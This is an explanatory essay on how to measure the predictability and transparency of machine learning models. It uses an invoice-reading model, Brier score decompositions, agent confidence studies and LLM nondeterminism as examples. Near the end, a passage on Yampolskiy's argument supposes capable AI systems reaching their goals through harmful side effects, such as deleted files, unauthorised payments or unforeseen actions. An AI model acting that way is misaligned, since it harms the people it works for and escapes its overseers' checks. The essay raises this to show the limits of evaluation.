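# Measuring the predictability of machine learning models and the quality of transparency

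## Predictability, transparency and the language of measurement

Predictability and transparency are among the properties that laws, standards and company policies call for in AI systems. A machine learning model is predictable to the extent that someone can tell in advance how it will behave. It is transparent to the extent that people can get the information they need about it or the organisation behind it. Measuring either property means assigning it a number or grade that a second tester could reproduce. Research on how to do this draws on machine learning, metrology (the science of measurement) and the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure political ideology and other things that cannot be observed directly.

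Calling a model "predictable" or "transparent" does not specify how to test the claim. Suppose a vendor uses both words, in good faith, to describe a language model to a city finance office that wants it to read suppliers' invoices and enter the amount due. To show that the model is predictable, the vendor could run the same invoice twice and compare the amounts, show that the error rate in March matched the one in February, or ask clerks to mark in advance the invoices that the model will misread. A model can pass the first test and fail the last if it enters the same amount each time but makes errors that the clerks did not foresee. "Transparent" is just as ambiguous, since one buyer would be satisfied with a long technical document while another would want the model to give its reasons for each amount.

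### The definitions in ISO/IEC 22989

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) is the field's international terminology standard, published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. According to its introduction, shared concepts should let people compare the quality of solutions on the market, as buyers need to. However, its scope does not include test methods.

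*What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a page from a planning group within the ISO/IEC committee on AI, reproduces an entry that defines predictability as a "property of an AI system that enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The drafters adapted this definition from a 2019 technical report in which the assumptions concerned personal data and its processing.

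The definition does not specify who makes the assumptions, what information they have, which feature of the output they are predicting, or how often an assumption must come true to count as reliable. Stakeholders can have very different information. The vendor's engineers may have logs of a million invoices, while the clerk has only a brochure, so the same model can be predictable to the engineers and baffling to the clerk. Any figure for predictability must therefore be reported with the predictor it applies to. A testable definition would be how accurately a stated predictor, with stated information, can anticipate a stated aspect of the system's behaviour.

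Reliability has a separate entry, which defines it as consistent intended behaviour and results. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes it from predictability because a failure can be predictable. A model that misreads every handwritten invoice is unreliable on handwriting, but a clerk who knows this can send those invoices to a colleague.

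Transparency has two entries, one for systems and one for organisations. A system is transparent if relevant stakeholders can get appropriate information about it, which, according to a note, could include details such as performance, limitations, design choices, data sources and labelling protocols. An organisation is transparent if it communicates appropriate activities and decisions to relevant stakeholders in a comprehensive, accessible and understandable way. If the vendor published full test results for the invoice model but did not disclose who decided to release it or why, the system would be transparent but the organisation would not.

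The wording also requires less of systems than of organisations, because only organisations have to make themselves understood. On a literal reading, a system can be transparent even if the information about it is in an unreadable 300-page annex. Both entries warn that some disclosures violate security, privacy or confidentiality, so disclosing more does not necessarily increase transparency.

Explainability is different from disclosure. The standard defines it as the property of a system to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand, in answer to the question "Why?". A vendor can disclose everything about a model's training data and test results even if the model gives no reason for any single amount, or disclose nothing about a model that produces a fluent reason for every amount. One can check disclosure by reading documents, but checking explanations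 requires running the model to find out whether the reasons it gives are the important factors behind its results.

Many documents treat explainability as part of transparency. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, uses transparency as an umbrella term for traceability, reproducibility and explainability. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) also places "explainable" under transparency, and cites Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires that users be able to interpret a system's output. The Act's wording makes this grouping understandable. ISO and IEC have not defined transparency consistently either. Their 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems defines it as the level of access to the algorithm and the data. Scores from these schemes are not comparable because they measure different things.

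### What a thermometer has that a benchmark lacks

Metrology has a vocabulary for describing what a number means, and a thermometer illustrates most of it. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a thermometer from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national metrology institute. The thermometer is a thermocouple, a sensor that produces a voltage when heated.

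*The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". When a furnace operator uses a voltage to find the temperature, the measurand is the temperature. Because the definition depends on intention, the analyst has to decide what the measurand is and state it. The temperature of the furnace air and that of the steel inside, for example, are different measurands.

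To get from volts to degrees, a laboratory calibrates the sensor. IAS (2022), an accreditation body, reproduces the official definition, which has two steps: establish how the instrument's indications relate to the values of reference standards, then use that relation to read unknown values. The references have their own calibrations against better references, up to the agreed international temperature scale. Traceability is this documented, unbroken chain, and every link in it adds some uncertainty, as Schlecht (2016), in *What Is Measurement Traceability?*, explains. (In machine learning "calibration" usually has another sense, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.)

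High temperatures degrade thermocouples, so their readings drift by an unknown amount. NPL put a small metal ingot inside the device to correct for this. The ingot melts at a known temperature, and the reading levels off while it melts, which gives a fixed point for recalibration.

Measurement uncertainty describes the spread of values that one can attribute to the measurand. Adel and colleagues regard a measurement without a stated uncertainty as incomplete. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, which became a conference paper in 2021, give the simplest model, for a person's height and a ruler:

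hᵢ = h + eᵢ

Here h is the true height, hᵢ is reading number i, and eᵢ is the error in that reading. If the errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, then the mean of 25 readings has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2 cm. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the readings share. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of self-reported height on dating websites, which both sexes overstate, men more than women. If men added 2 cm on average (an invented figure), the mean height from a million male profiles would be very precise but 2 cm too high.

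Repeatability is agreement between results when someone measures the same thing again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement when the conditions change, for instance with another laboratory or instrument. Social scientists study a related property called test-retest reliability. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in which a statistical model rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. It gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

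Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. A test can lack it even if it gives the same result every time. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models used to select American patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a proxy. But cost depends on access to care as well as on health, and Black patients with the same needs had generated lower costs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, although racial disparities in health would suggest, if anything, the opposite pattern, and rerunning the model would not have corrected this.

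### Which terms carry over

Most of this vocabulary applies to a language model without much strain. For the finance office it would look roughly like this.

| Term | Predictability of the invoice model | Transparency of the vendor's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Accuracy of a named person's forecasts about a named outcome | Unsettled until someone decides which information, and for whom |
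| Uncertainty | Margin of error from the sample of invoices | Disagreement between scorers gives part of it |
| Repeatability | Same invoice and settings, second run | Same scorer and document, a month later |
| Reproducibility | New hardware, wording or laboratory | A second team of scorers |
| Traceability | Partial: outcomes check forecasts, but people label the outcomes | None |
| Construct validity | Applies in full | Applies in full |

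Evaluators often neglect even the easy parts of measurement. Keller, Steed and Bergman of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, and that some benchmark results lack error bars. Their example of a validity problem is a claim about "mathematical reasoning" based on accuracy at answering maths problems.

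The analogy fails on traceability. Predictability has a partial substitute for it, because a forecast can eventually be checked against an outcome. If a clerk predicts that the model will misread an invoice, we can check whether it did. That check still depends on an answer key that a person typed. For this reason, ISO/IEC warn that a "ground truth" label need not match the real-world value. An answer key is good enough for checking the amount on an invoice, but much less so for judging whether a reply was harmful.

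No reference document of known transparency exists to correct a scorer whose standards drift, in the way that the melting point of a pure metal can be used to correct a thermometer. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the general point that abstract concepts lack directly observable, universally agreed labels to check a measurement against. Comparing a new transparency score with an older one helps only if someone has validated the older one. Jacobs and Wallach warn, for example, that crime-risk scores built on arrest records will tend to agree with each other because they all count arrests rather than crimes. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported no metrics designed specifically to quantify the transparency of AI outcomes, and offered criteria to consider instead.

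*The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a position paper from NPL, argues that expertise in tracing measurements back to a primary standard can extend to the whole life of an AI system, so that users can quantify their confidence in its data and algorithms. This is plausible where the data come from sensors, and Adel and colleagues accordingly want to trace a neural network's inputs back to a measuring device. A language model's input is text, which does not come from a measuring device. A record of the text's provenance is still useful, but it does not provide calibration.

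### Grades are not quantities

A thermometer has a fixed unit, so a difference of 20 kelvin is the same at 300 kelvin as at 1,000. Grades for disclosure rarely have this property. Measurement theory distinguishes four kinds of scale. A nominal scale sorts things into categories without order, such as the language of a document. An ordinal scale ranks them but leaves the distances between ranks undefined, as with the grades "none", "partial" and "full". On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal numerical differences represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for kelvin or for the number of invoices misread.

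Averages on an ordinal scale can mislead. Suppose vendor A gives partial information about both its training data and its tests, while vendor B gives none about its training data and full information about its tests. Coding the grades none, partial and full as 0, 1 and 2 gives both vendors an average of 1. Coding them as 0, 1 and 3 puts B ahead, 1.5 to 1, and coding them as 0, 2 and 3 puts A ahead, 2 to 1.5. All three codings preserve the order of the grades, which is all that an ordinal scale provides, so the vendors' ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

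This does not rule out averages, but anyone who uses one should show that the step from "none" to "partial" is worth as much as the step from "partial" to "full", and that openness about tests makes up for silence about training data. Wallach and colleagues treat such questions as matters of structural validity, which concerns whether the rule for combining the parts matches the way the parts relate to the concept. In their running example, which counts demeaning phrases in a model's output, addition is easy to defend.

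Treating a score on a yes-or-no checklist as a measure of transparency requires justification. The number of items a vendor satisfies is a true count of items, with a zero and a unit, but whether it also measures transparency depends on who wrote the list and why. Without an argument that it does, it is safer to report the share of items at each grade, which stays the same however the grades are recoded.

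Metrologists disagree about what counts as a quantity. One comment on a draft of ISO/IEC's revised *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* proposed that "quantity" should cover anything that can be compared by ratio, by order or only by equivalence. According to the record at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the drafters rejected the proposal on the grounds that "nominal quantity" contradicts a century-long tradition. The revised text went to ballot in April 2026.

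### From a concept to a score

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The background concept is the loose cluster of meanings people attach to a word. Systematisation narrows the cluster to an explicit definition, with indicators (variables that capture observable signs) and a rule for combining them. Operationalisation turns the definition into instruments, such as instructions for human graders or a scoring formula. Applying the instruments to data yields measurements, and the last step is to check their validity and, if necessary, return to an earlier level.

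For the finance office, the background concept is the "reliable assumptions" of the ISO/IEC definition. A systematised version might be how accurately a clerk can forecast whether the model will enter the right amount, after reading the vendor's documentation and seeing 50 past results. The indicators are the clerk's stated probability and whether the amount was right. The instruments are the clerk's instructions, the answer key and a formula for scoring forecasts. The measurement is the score, with its uncertainty, on say 400 invoices drawn at random from the last quarter.

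Replacing the clerk with one of the vendor's engineers changes the concept being measured, while replacing the scoring formula changes only the instrument. The finance office can debate whether to use the clerk or the engineer without knowing any statistics, and it should, because that choice determines what it is paying for. This is the main practical reason Wallach and colleagues give for writing the definition down before anyone builds a test. They also stress the choice of population. A sample of last quarter's invoices, for example, can't support claims about new suppliers with unfamiliar layouts.

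They argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation counts. Scores on mathematical tasks have correlated with how often particular numbers occur in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still describes attention to construct validity in AI evaluation practice as limited.

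Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity, from whether a result looks reasonable to what happens once people start using it. Two would be especially useful to the finance office. Predictive validity means that a score predicts something outside the test, such as the number of wrong payments the office has to reverse next quarter. Discriminant validity means that the score isn't tracking some other concept. A transparency score lacks discriminant validity if it rises with the length of the vendor's documents regardless of their content, because it is then measuring length.

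*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) shows how much the systematised concept matters. The researchers asked 20 crowdworkers what it means to understand an AI system, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. They then asked another 20 what it means to feel able to predict one. One answered that "given a certain input it should always produce the same output", which is closer to repeatability. The resulting scale measures how far users *feel* able to predict a system. That is reasonable to want to know, but a clerk who is confident and wrong would also give a high score, so the scale cannot establish that anyone's assumptions are reliable.

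Wallach and colleagues report the objection that existing evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. That may be a fair answer for a developer comparing two versions of its own model, but it is a poor one for a buyer who has to write the word "predictable" into a contract. The effort required is an objection that is harder to answer, since somebody has to write a specification for every concept. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) addresses that part of the work with a structured template for the definition, the "concept spec", and a worksheet for judging the quality of the result.

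## Defining predictability as a score

The finance office has to decide what its clerk is forecasting about the invoice model before it can score the forecasts. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the subject as a separate research field, defines predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate the key "validity indicators" of AI systems and their surroundings. These indicators are measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. Under this definition, the clerk only has to forecast whether the model will enter the right amount, not what amount it will enter. The paper calls the model's task the "base problem" and the forecaster's task the "alt problem".

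### Six cars with the same average

The paper's main illustration is a set of six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. All six have an average performance of 62.5% across roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are, so a buyer couldn't choose between them on average performance. Car A's results depend mostly on the bends, so a passenger with a map can predict fairly well whether a trip will succeed. Car B's results depend mostly on the fog. For C and D, the passenger needs to know about both, and for E and F even that doesn't help much, because no simple rule links the two features to the results. The owner of car A can reduce failures by keeping it off winding roads, but no similar precaution is available for car E.

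To express this as a number, the paper defines *un*predictability as the lowest average penalty that any permitted forecaster can achieve. For a system with no memory of earlier tasks, the formula is:

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)], with the minimum over all p̂ in F_b

Here i is a task, s is the system and u is the user. V is the result before anyone knows it, v is the actual result, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure, and p̂ gives the forecaster's probabilities for V. S penalises a forecast according to how far it was from the result, and E averages the penalties over the range of cases. F_b is the family of forecasters under consideration, limited by a budget b of computing power, memory, time or data. The lower Q is, the more predictable the system.

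Q depends heavily on the family F_b. If F_b contains only simple S-shaped (logistic) curves that use one feature of the road, Q is low for cars A and B and higher for C and D. Allowing two features lowers Q for C and D, even though the cars are the same. The right family depends on the purpose. According to the paper, legal liability depends on whether any available and diligent method could have foreseen the harm, so the family can include forecasters much stronger than a clerk working from a brochure.

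An evaluator can't observe the minimum directly. Testing one forecaster gives only an upper bound on Q, apart from sampling error, because someone may later find a better forecaster.

A complete claim about predictability specifies the system, the behaviour, the forecaster, the forecaster's information and the range of inputs. The clerk's test on 400 of last quarter's invoices specifies all of these except the model's version. Leaving out any part makes the score hard to use. For example, a vendor that doesn't have to state the range of inputs could test the model only on typed invoices, where the model never fails, and report a perfect score that is worthless to an office that also receives handwritten ones.

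### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is a common choice for the penalty S. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, and much of the later theory also comes from weather forecasting. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the usual form for events that either happen or don't:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pₙ − yₙ)²

The forecast probability for case n is pₙ, and yₙ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% followed by a success costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, while the same forecast followed by a failure costs 0.49. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's original version gives values twice as large, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.)

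Suppose that a clerk gives the same forecast p to a group of invoices, and that the model gets a share q of them right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the average penalty in such a group:

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only (p − q)² depends on the forecast, and it is 0 when p equals q. The clerk therefore gets the best expected score by stating an honest estimate, and exaggerating in either direction worsens that score. Statisticians call a scoring formula with this property "strictly proper".

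The remaining part, q(1 − q), is the variation in results within the group. Averaged over all groups, it equals the total variation in results minus the variation between groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) points out that this is the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics. Give each group k a weight wₖ equal to its share of the invoices, and write ȳ for the overall success rate. The whole score is then:

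Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The three terms are called, in order, reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and the decomposition comes from a 1973 paper by Allan Murphy. The name "reliability" is unfortunate, because the term measures calibration error rather than whether the AI system is reliable, and a *lower* value is better. Resolution is high when the forecaster separates the cases that will succeed from those that will fail. Uncertainty depends only on the success rate, so it is the same for every forecaster. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to other proper scores, so an evaluator who prefers a different penalty can still separate these three parts.

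A forecaster who knew only the base rate, meaning the overall success rate, would give every invoice the forecast ȳ and score ȳ(1 − ȳ). The skill score compares a forecaster with this benchmark:

Skill = 1 − Brier / [ȳ(1 − ȳ)]

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and forecasts that only match the base rate have a skill of 0. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (2024) explains that a negative value means the benchmark did better. *Skill and reliability of seasonal forecasts for the Chinese energy sector* (2017) states equivalently that skill is positive when resolution is greater than the reliability term.

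### Three invoice models that are right 80% of the time

Suppose the finance office tests three models, and each gets 80% of the invoices right. Model A misreads every handwritten invoice and no others, and a fifth of the invoices are handwritten. Model B's errors show no pattern the clerk can find. Model C is right 95% of the time on invoices from regular suppliers and 65% on those from new suppliers, and each group makes up half the pile.

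For A, a clerk who looks for handwriting is always right and scores 0. For B, the best available forecast is 0.8 every time, which scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. For C, a forecast of 0.95 on one half scores 0.0475 and a forecast of 0.65 on the other half scores 0.2275, for an average of 0.1375. The table also includes two less capable forecasters.

| Model and forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | Skill |
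|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clerk looks for handwriting | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |
| A, clerk always forecasts 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| B, clerk always forecasts 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| B, clerk always expects success | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| C, clerk knows the supplier type | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1375 | 0.14 |

A poor forecaster can make a system look less predictable than it is. The clerk who always expects B to succeed scores 0.20, which is worse than the skill score's benchmark by a quarter of the benchmark's value. That difference comes from the clerk's overconfidence and doesn't measure B's predictability. Likewise, a clerk who hasn't noticed the handwriting will find A and B equally predictable.

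A forecaster with some information can even score worse than one who always gives the base rate. In an example from Siegert, the forecaster gives the correct probability for five of six equally common kinds of case but forecasts 100% for the sixth, which happens 55% of the time. The resolution is about 0.029 and the reliability term about 0.034, so the forecaster scores slightly worse than someone who gave the base rate of 30% every time.

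Model C's skill of 0.14 is very useful to the office, even though it sounds low. Seven-eighths of C's errors are on invoices from new suppliers, so staff could catch most of them by checking half of the invoices. Skill measures the quality of the forecasts on a squared scale, not how much money or work they save.

The choice of benchmark also matters when a test covers several systems. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports forecasts of whether AI agents would complete navigation tasks in the AnimalAI Olympics, a contest. Always predicting the more common result gave a Brier score of 0.453, using the overall success rate as the forecast gave 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate gave 0.176. A statistical model that used the agent's identity, the size of the reward, its distance and one coordinate of its position scored 0.154. The model's skill is 0.38 when measured against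 the overall success rate, but only about 0.13 when measured against each agent's own rate. The second figure is closer to what a buyer needs after choosing an agent.

Small samples can make forecasts appear more skillful than they are. Siegert simulated sets of 250 forecasts and found that the usual estimates of reliability and resolution were each about 0.003 too high on average. The problem is worse when someone builds a forecaster and scores it on the same data. Suppose the office had 50 results from model B, sorted the invoices into ten arbitrary groups of five, and used each group's success rate as its forecast. Chance differences between the groups would produce an apparent skill of about 0.18, which is more than C's true skill. Evaluators should therefore score a forecaster on cases that weren't used to build it.

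### When the agent forecasts its own success

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied the Brier score to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general-assistant tasks (the GAIA benchmark) and simulated airline customer service (τ-bench). After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded. The predictability score was 1 minus the Brier score of those ratings.

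Here the agent is the forecaster, and its information includes everything that happened during the task. Its forecast can help a user who has a finished result decide whether to check it. The forecast is less useful to someone deciding whether to give the agent the task, because it comes too late.

Rabanser and colleagues also reported calibration separately from discrimination, which is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it had not, and in some of the newest models it was worse. A user of those models could trust the average confidence figure more than before, but could not pick out the bad results any better.

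If invoice model B attached a confidence of 80% to every amount, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the clerk would still not know which amounts to check. This is a reason not to treat predictability as calibration alone, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) does in its list of reliability dimensions.

One minus the Brier score depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks and always states 95% confidence gets 0.95, whereas one that succeeds on 80% and always states 80% gets 0.84. Neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures, and both have a skill of 0. A comparison of agents of different ability should therefore include skill or discrimination as well.

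The answer key also affects these scores. An earlier team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 for their main results. Switching from the full set to these 26 tasks improved predictability more than any other dimension. They attribute this to the faulty key, which makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

### Accuracy, determinism and chance

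The three invoice models have the same accuracy but very different predictability. In other cases, a buyer may have to give up some accuracy for predictability, or the reverse. In the AnimalAI contest, Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests that Juohmaru could therefore be the better choice.

Rabanser and colleagues go further and prefer foreseeable failures to rare ones that come without warning. Whether they are right depends on how rare the unforeseen failures are. The finance office would be right to prefer model A to model B, because it can avoid all of A's errors by sending handwritten invoices to a colleague. If B's error rate were one in 10,000 instead of one in five, the office would probably choose B and accept an occasional unforeseen error.

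Predictability is also separate from reliability, as model A's foreseeable failures on handwriting show, and from determinism, which means that the same input always produces the same output. A deterministic model's errors can still be hard to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a classifier that assigns the same label to everything. Its output is trivial to predict, but predicting where it will be wrong requires solving the original classification problem. Similarly, if an invoice model entered £100 every time, the clerk would know the output in advance but would have to read each invoice to find out whether £100 was correct. A model whose wording varies from run to run is not deterministic, but it can still be perfectly predictable on the amount.

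Forecasts can fail because of chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The paper illustrates chance with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who knows this probability exactly still gets an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and further study of the coin will not improve it.

Model B's 0.16 could have either cause. Its errors might be random, like the coin, or they might all occur on low-resolution scans, which the clerk never thought to check. In the second case, B would become as predictable as A once a colleague noticed the pattern. The "uncertainty" term in the decomposition doesn't show which cause applies, since it is also 0.16 for model A, whose behavior isn't random at all.

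Running the same invoices repeatedly helps to separate the causes. If each invoice succeeds on 80% of runs, with everything the clerk could know held fixed, no forecast made before the run can have an expected score below 0.16. If the same invoices fail every time, the lowest possible expected score is 0, and the forecaster is missing some knowledge. Even then, people may never find the missing pattern, or it may be too complex to use.

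### Systems that always fail, chaotic systems and creative ones

A system that always fails or always succeeds is perfectly predictable, but its skill score is undefined. A forecaster who is certain of the right outcome every time gets a perfect 0, but so does the base-rate forecast, so calculating the skill score requires dividing zero by zero.

This is the main reason to report predictability together with performance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests finding the "validity envelope", the largest set of cases in which expected performance is above one threshold and the forecaster's average penalty is below another. Suppose the office wants at least 90% of amounts to be right and a Brier score of at most 0.05. Model A meets both conditions on the typed invoices, which are 80% of the pile. Model C meets them on the half from regular suppliers, where its Brier score is 0.0475.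 Model B has no envelope that the clerk can identify, and neither does a system that always fails.

The same edge case underlies the objection, discussed by Rabanser and colleagues, that separate tests of predictability will become redundant once models are good enough. They accept this for a perfect model but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. A high success rate also doesn't, by itself, make the remaining failures easier to foresee. If a model succeeded on 99% of tasks and failed at random on the rest, its Brier score would be only 0.0099, but its skill would be 0.

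Chaotic systems follow fixed rules, but tiny differences in their starting conditions grow until they ruin any detailed forecast. If the family of forecasters includes every computable function, a deterministic system has a Q of 0, because one of those functions reproduces it exactly. Finding that function may be intractable, however, so Q can still be high with any realistic budget. Predictability therefore depends on the forecaster's resources, even when the system is deterministic.

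A less detailed forecast may succeed where a detailed one fails. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by fixed rules. They found that some processes are predictable at a coarser level of description even though there is no shortcut for computing their exact behaviour. An evaluator can likewise ask only whether an agent will finish a task within an hour, and not in what order it will take its steps.

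Users of a creative system may want its outputs to surprise them but still want to predict whether the result will meet their needs. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but not much use. This objection to predictable outputs mostly disappears when the forecast concerns an outcome. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a client who wants a marketing speech with original content but would still like to know in advance whether it will follow the outline, avoid offensive material and persuade the audience.

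### Can anyone predict a more capable system?

Yampolskiy argues that there is a limit that better forecasting can't remove. His claim is that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if its final goals are known. The proof is short and works by contradiction:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than every person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
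3. Anyone who can predict a decision can make the same decision.
4. Anyone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
5. The person would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. So no such person exists.

Chess shows why the argument is attractive. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, points out that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as it did by making those moves. To build a machine that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up knowing its moves in advance.

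Anyone who can predict a chess program's moves can also make them, but even a weak player might predict them by running a second copy of the program on the same hardware. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid". In terms of the formula for Q, the proof applies to forecasters whose budget is too small to run the system or another one as capable.

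The step from making the same decisions to being equally smart is weaker, because it holds only if the predictions cover everything the superintelligence does. A clerk could read a pile of clear, typed invoices and predict every amount that a superintelligent model would enter from them, without being superintelligent. The proof shows that an unaided person must get some decisions wrong, but not whether that means one in ten or one in a million, or whether the errors matter.

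Yampolskiy concedes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and the Brier score measures how good such prediction is. He also proposes a rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the system and the forecaster. He offers no data for this rule, and he quotes a passage from Arbital that counts against it. According to the passage, a system could be less competent than a human overall and still be hard to predict, because it searches among options that people handle badly.

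The best-known reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, predates the proof. Yudkowsky can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, one of the strongest chess players in history, but he can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. The visitor needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

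Yampolskiy cites this essay and accepts that people can sometimes predict overall outcomes, so the two positions are closer than they look. His claim is about actions and the reply is about outcomes, so whether a powerful system counts as predictable depends on which of these an evaluator scores.

Scoring the chess forecast also shows how much information it contains. Suppose an engine wins 99% of its games against club players, counting draws as not winning (all figures here are invented). A forecast of 0.99 for each game has an excellent Brier score of 0.0099, but its skill is 0 because it only restates the base rate. Now suppose half of the games are against an equally strong engine, where it wins 50%. A forecaster who knows the opponent in each game gets a Brier score of 0.13 and a skill of about 0.32. The Brier score is worse, but the forecaster has information about *which* games the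 engine will win. The Brier score is more useful to someone who needs assurance that a system will succeed, while skill is more useful to someone deciding when to use it.

The reply is less reassuring outside chess. The rules of the game fix a chess engine's goal, but Yampolskiy points out that in harder cases people may not know a system's goal precisely. He adds that a system can reach a goal in a great many ways, most of which have harmful side effects. For example, the visitor can correctly expect to reach the airport without knowing whether the friend will run a red light.

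Evaluators can treat "will the driver run a red light?" as another yes-or-no outcome and score forecasts of it in the usual way. For AI agents, they can do the same with deleted files or unauthorised payments. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because evaluators can only score forecasts about harms that someone thought to list, and a more capable system may act in ways that nobody imagined.

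## Whether the same input gives the same result

If the finance office enters the same invoice twice, the model may return two different amounts. This variation limits how accurate any forecast can be, but it doesn't by itself make the model unpredictable, because predictability depends on how well a specified forecaster can anticipate the results.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the answer should never vary, but in practice it does, both on commercial services and on users' own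 machines. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

### How other people's requests change the answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits for most numbers, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary code, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

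Generating text doesn't require a graphics processor (GPU) to add numbers in the order in which its cores finish their work. That order is unpredictable, and it is the usual explanation for why the order of addition would change between two runs. To test this explanation, the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit.

The batch size does change, because a server handles several users' requests together and the number in each batch depends on how busy it is. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes. Each core can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between cores and combines the parts at the end, which changes the rounding. The clerk's invoice can therefore produce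 slightly different numbers at midday and at midnight. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no single user controls what the others send.

The lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

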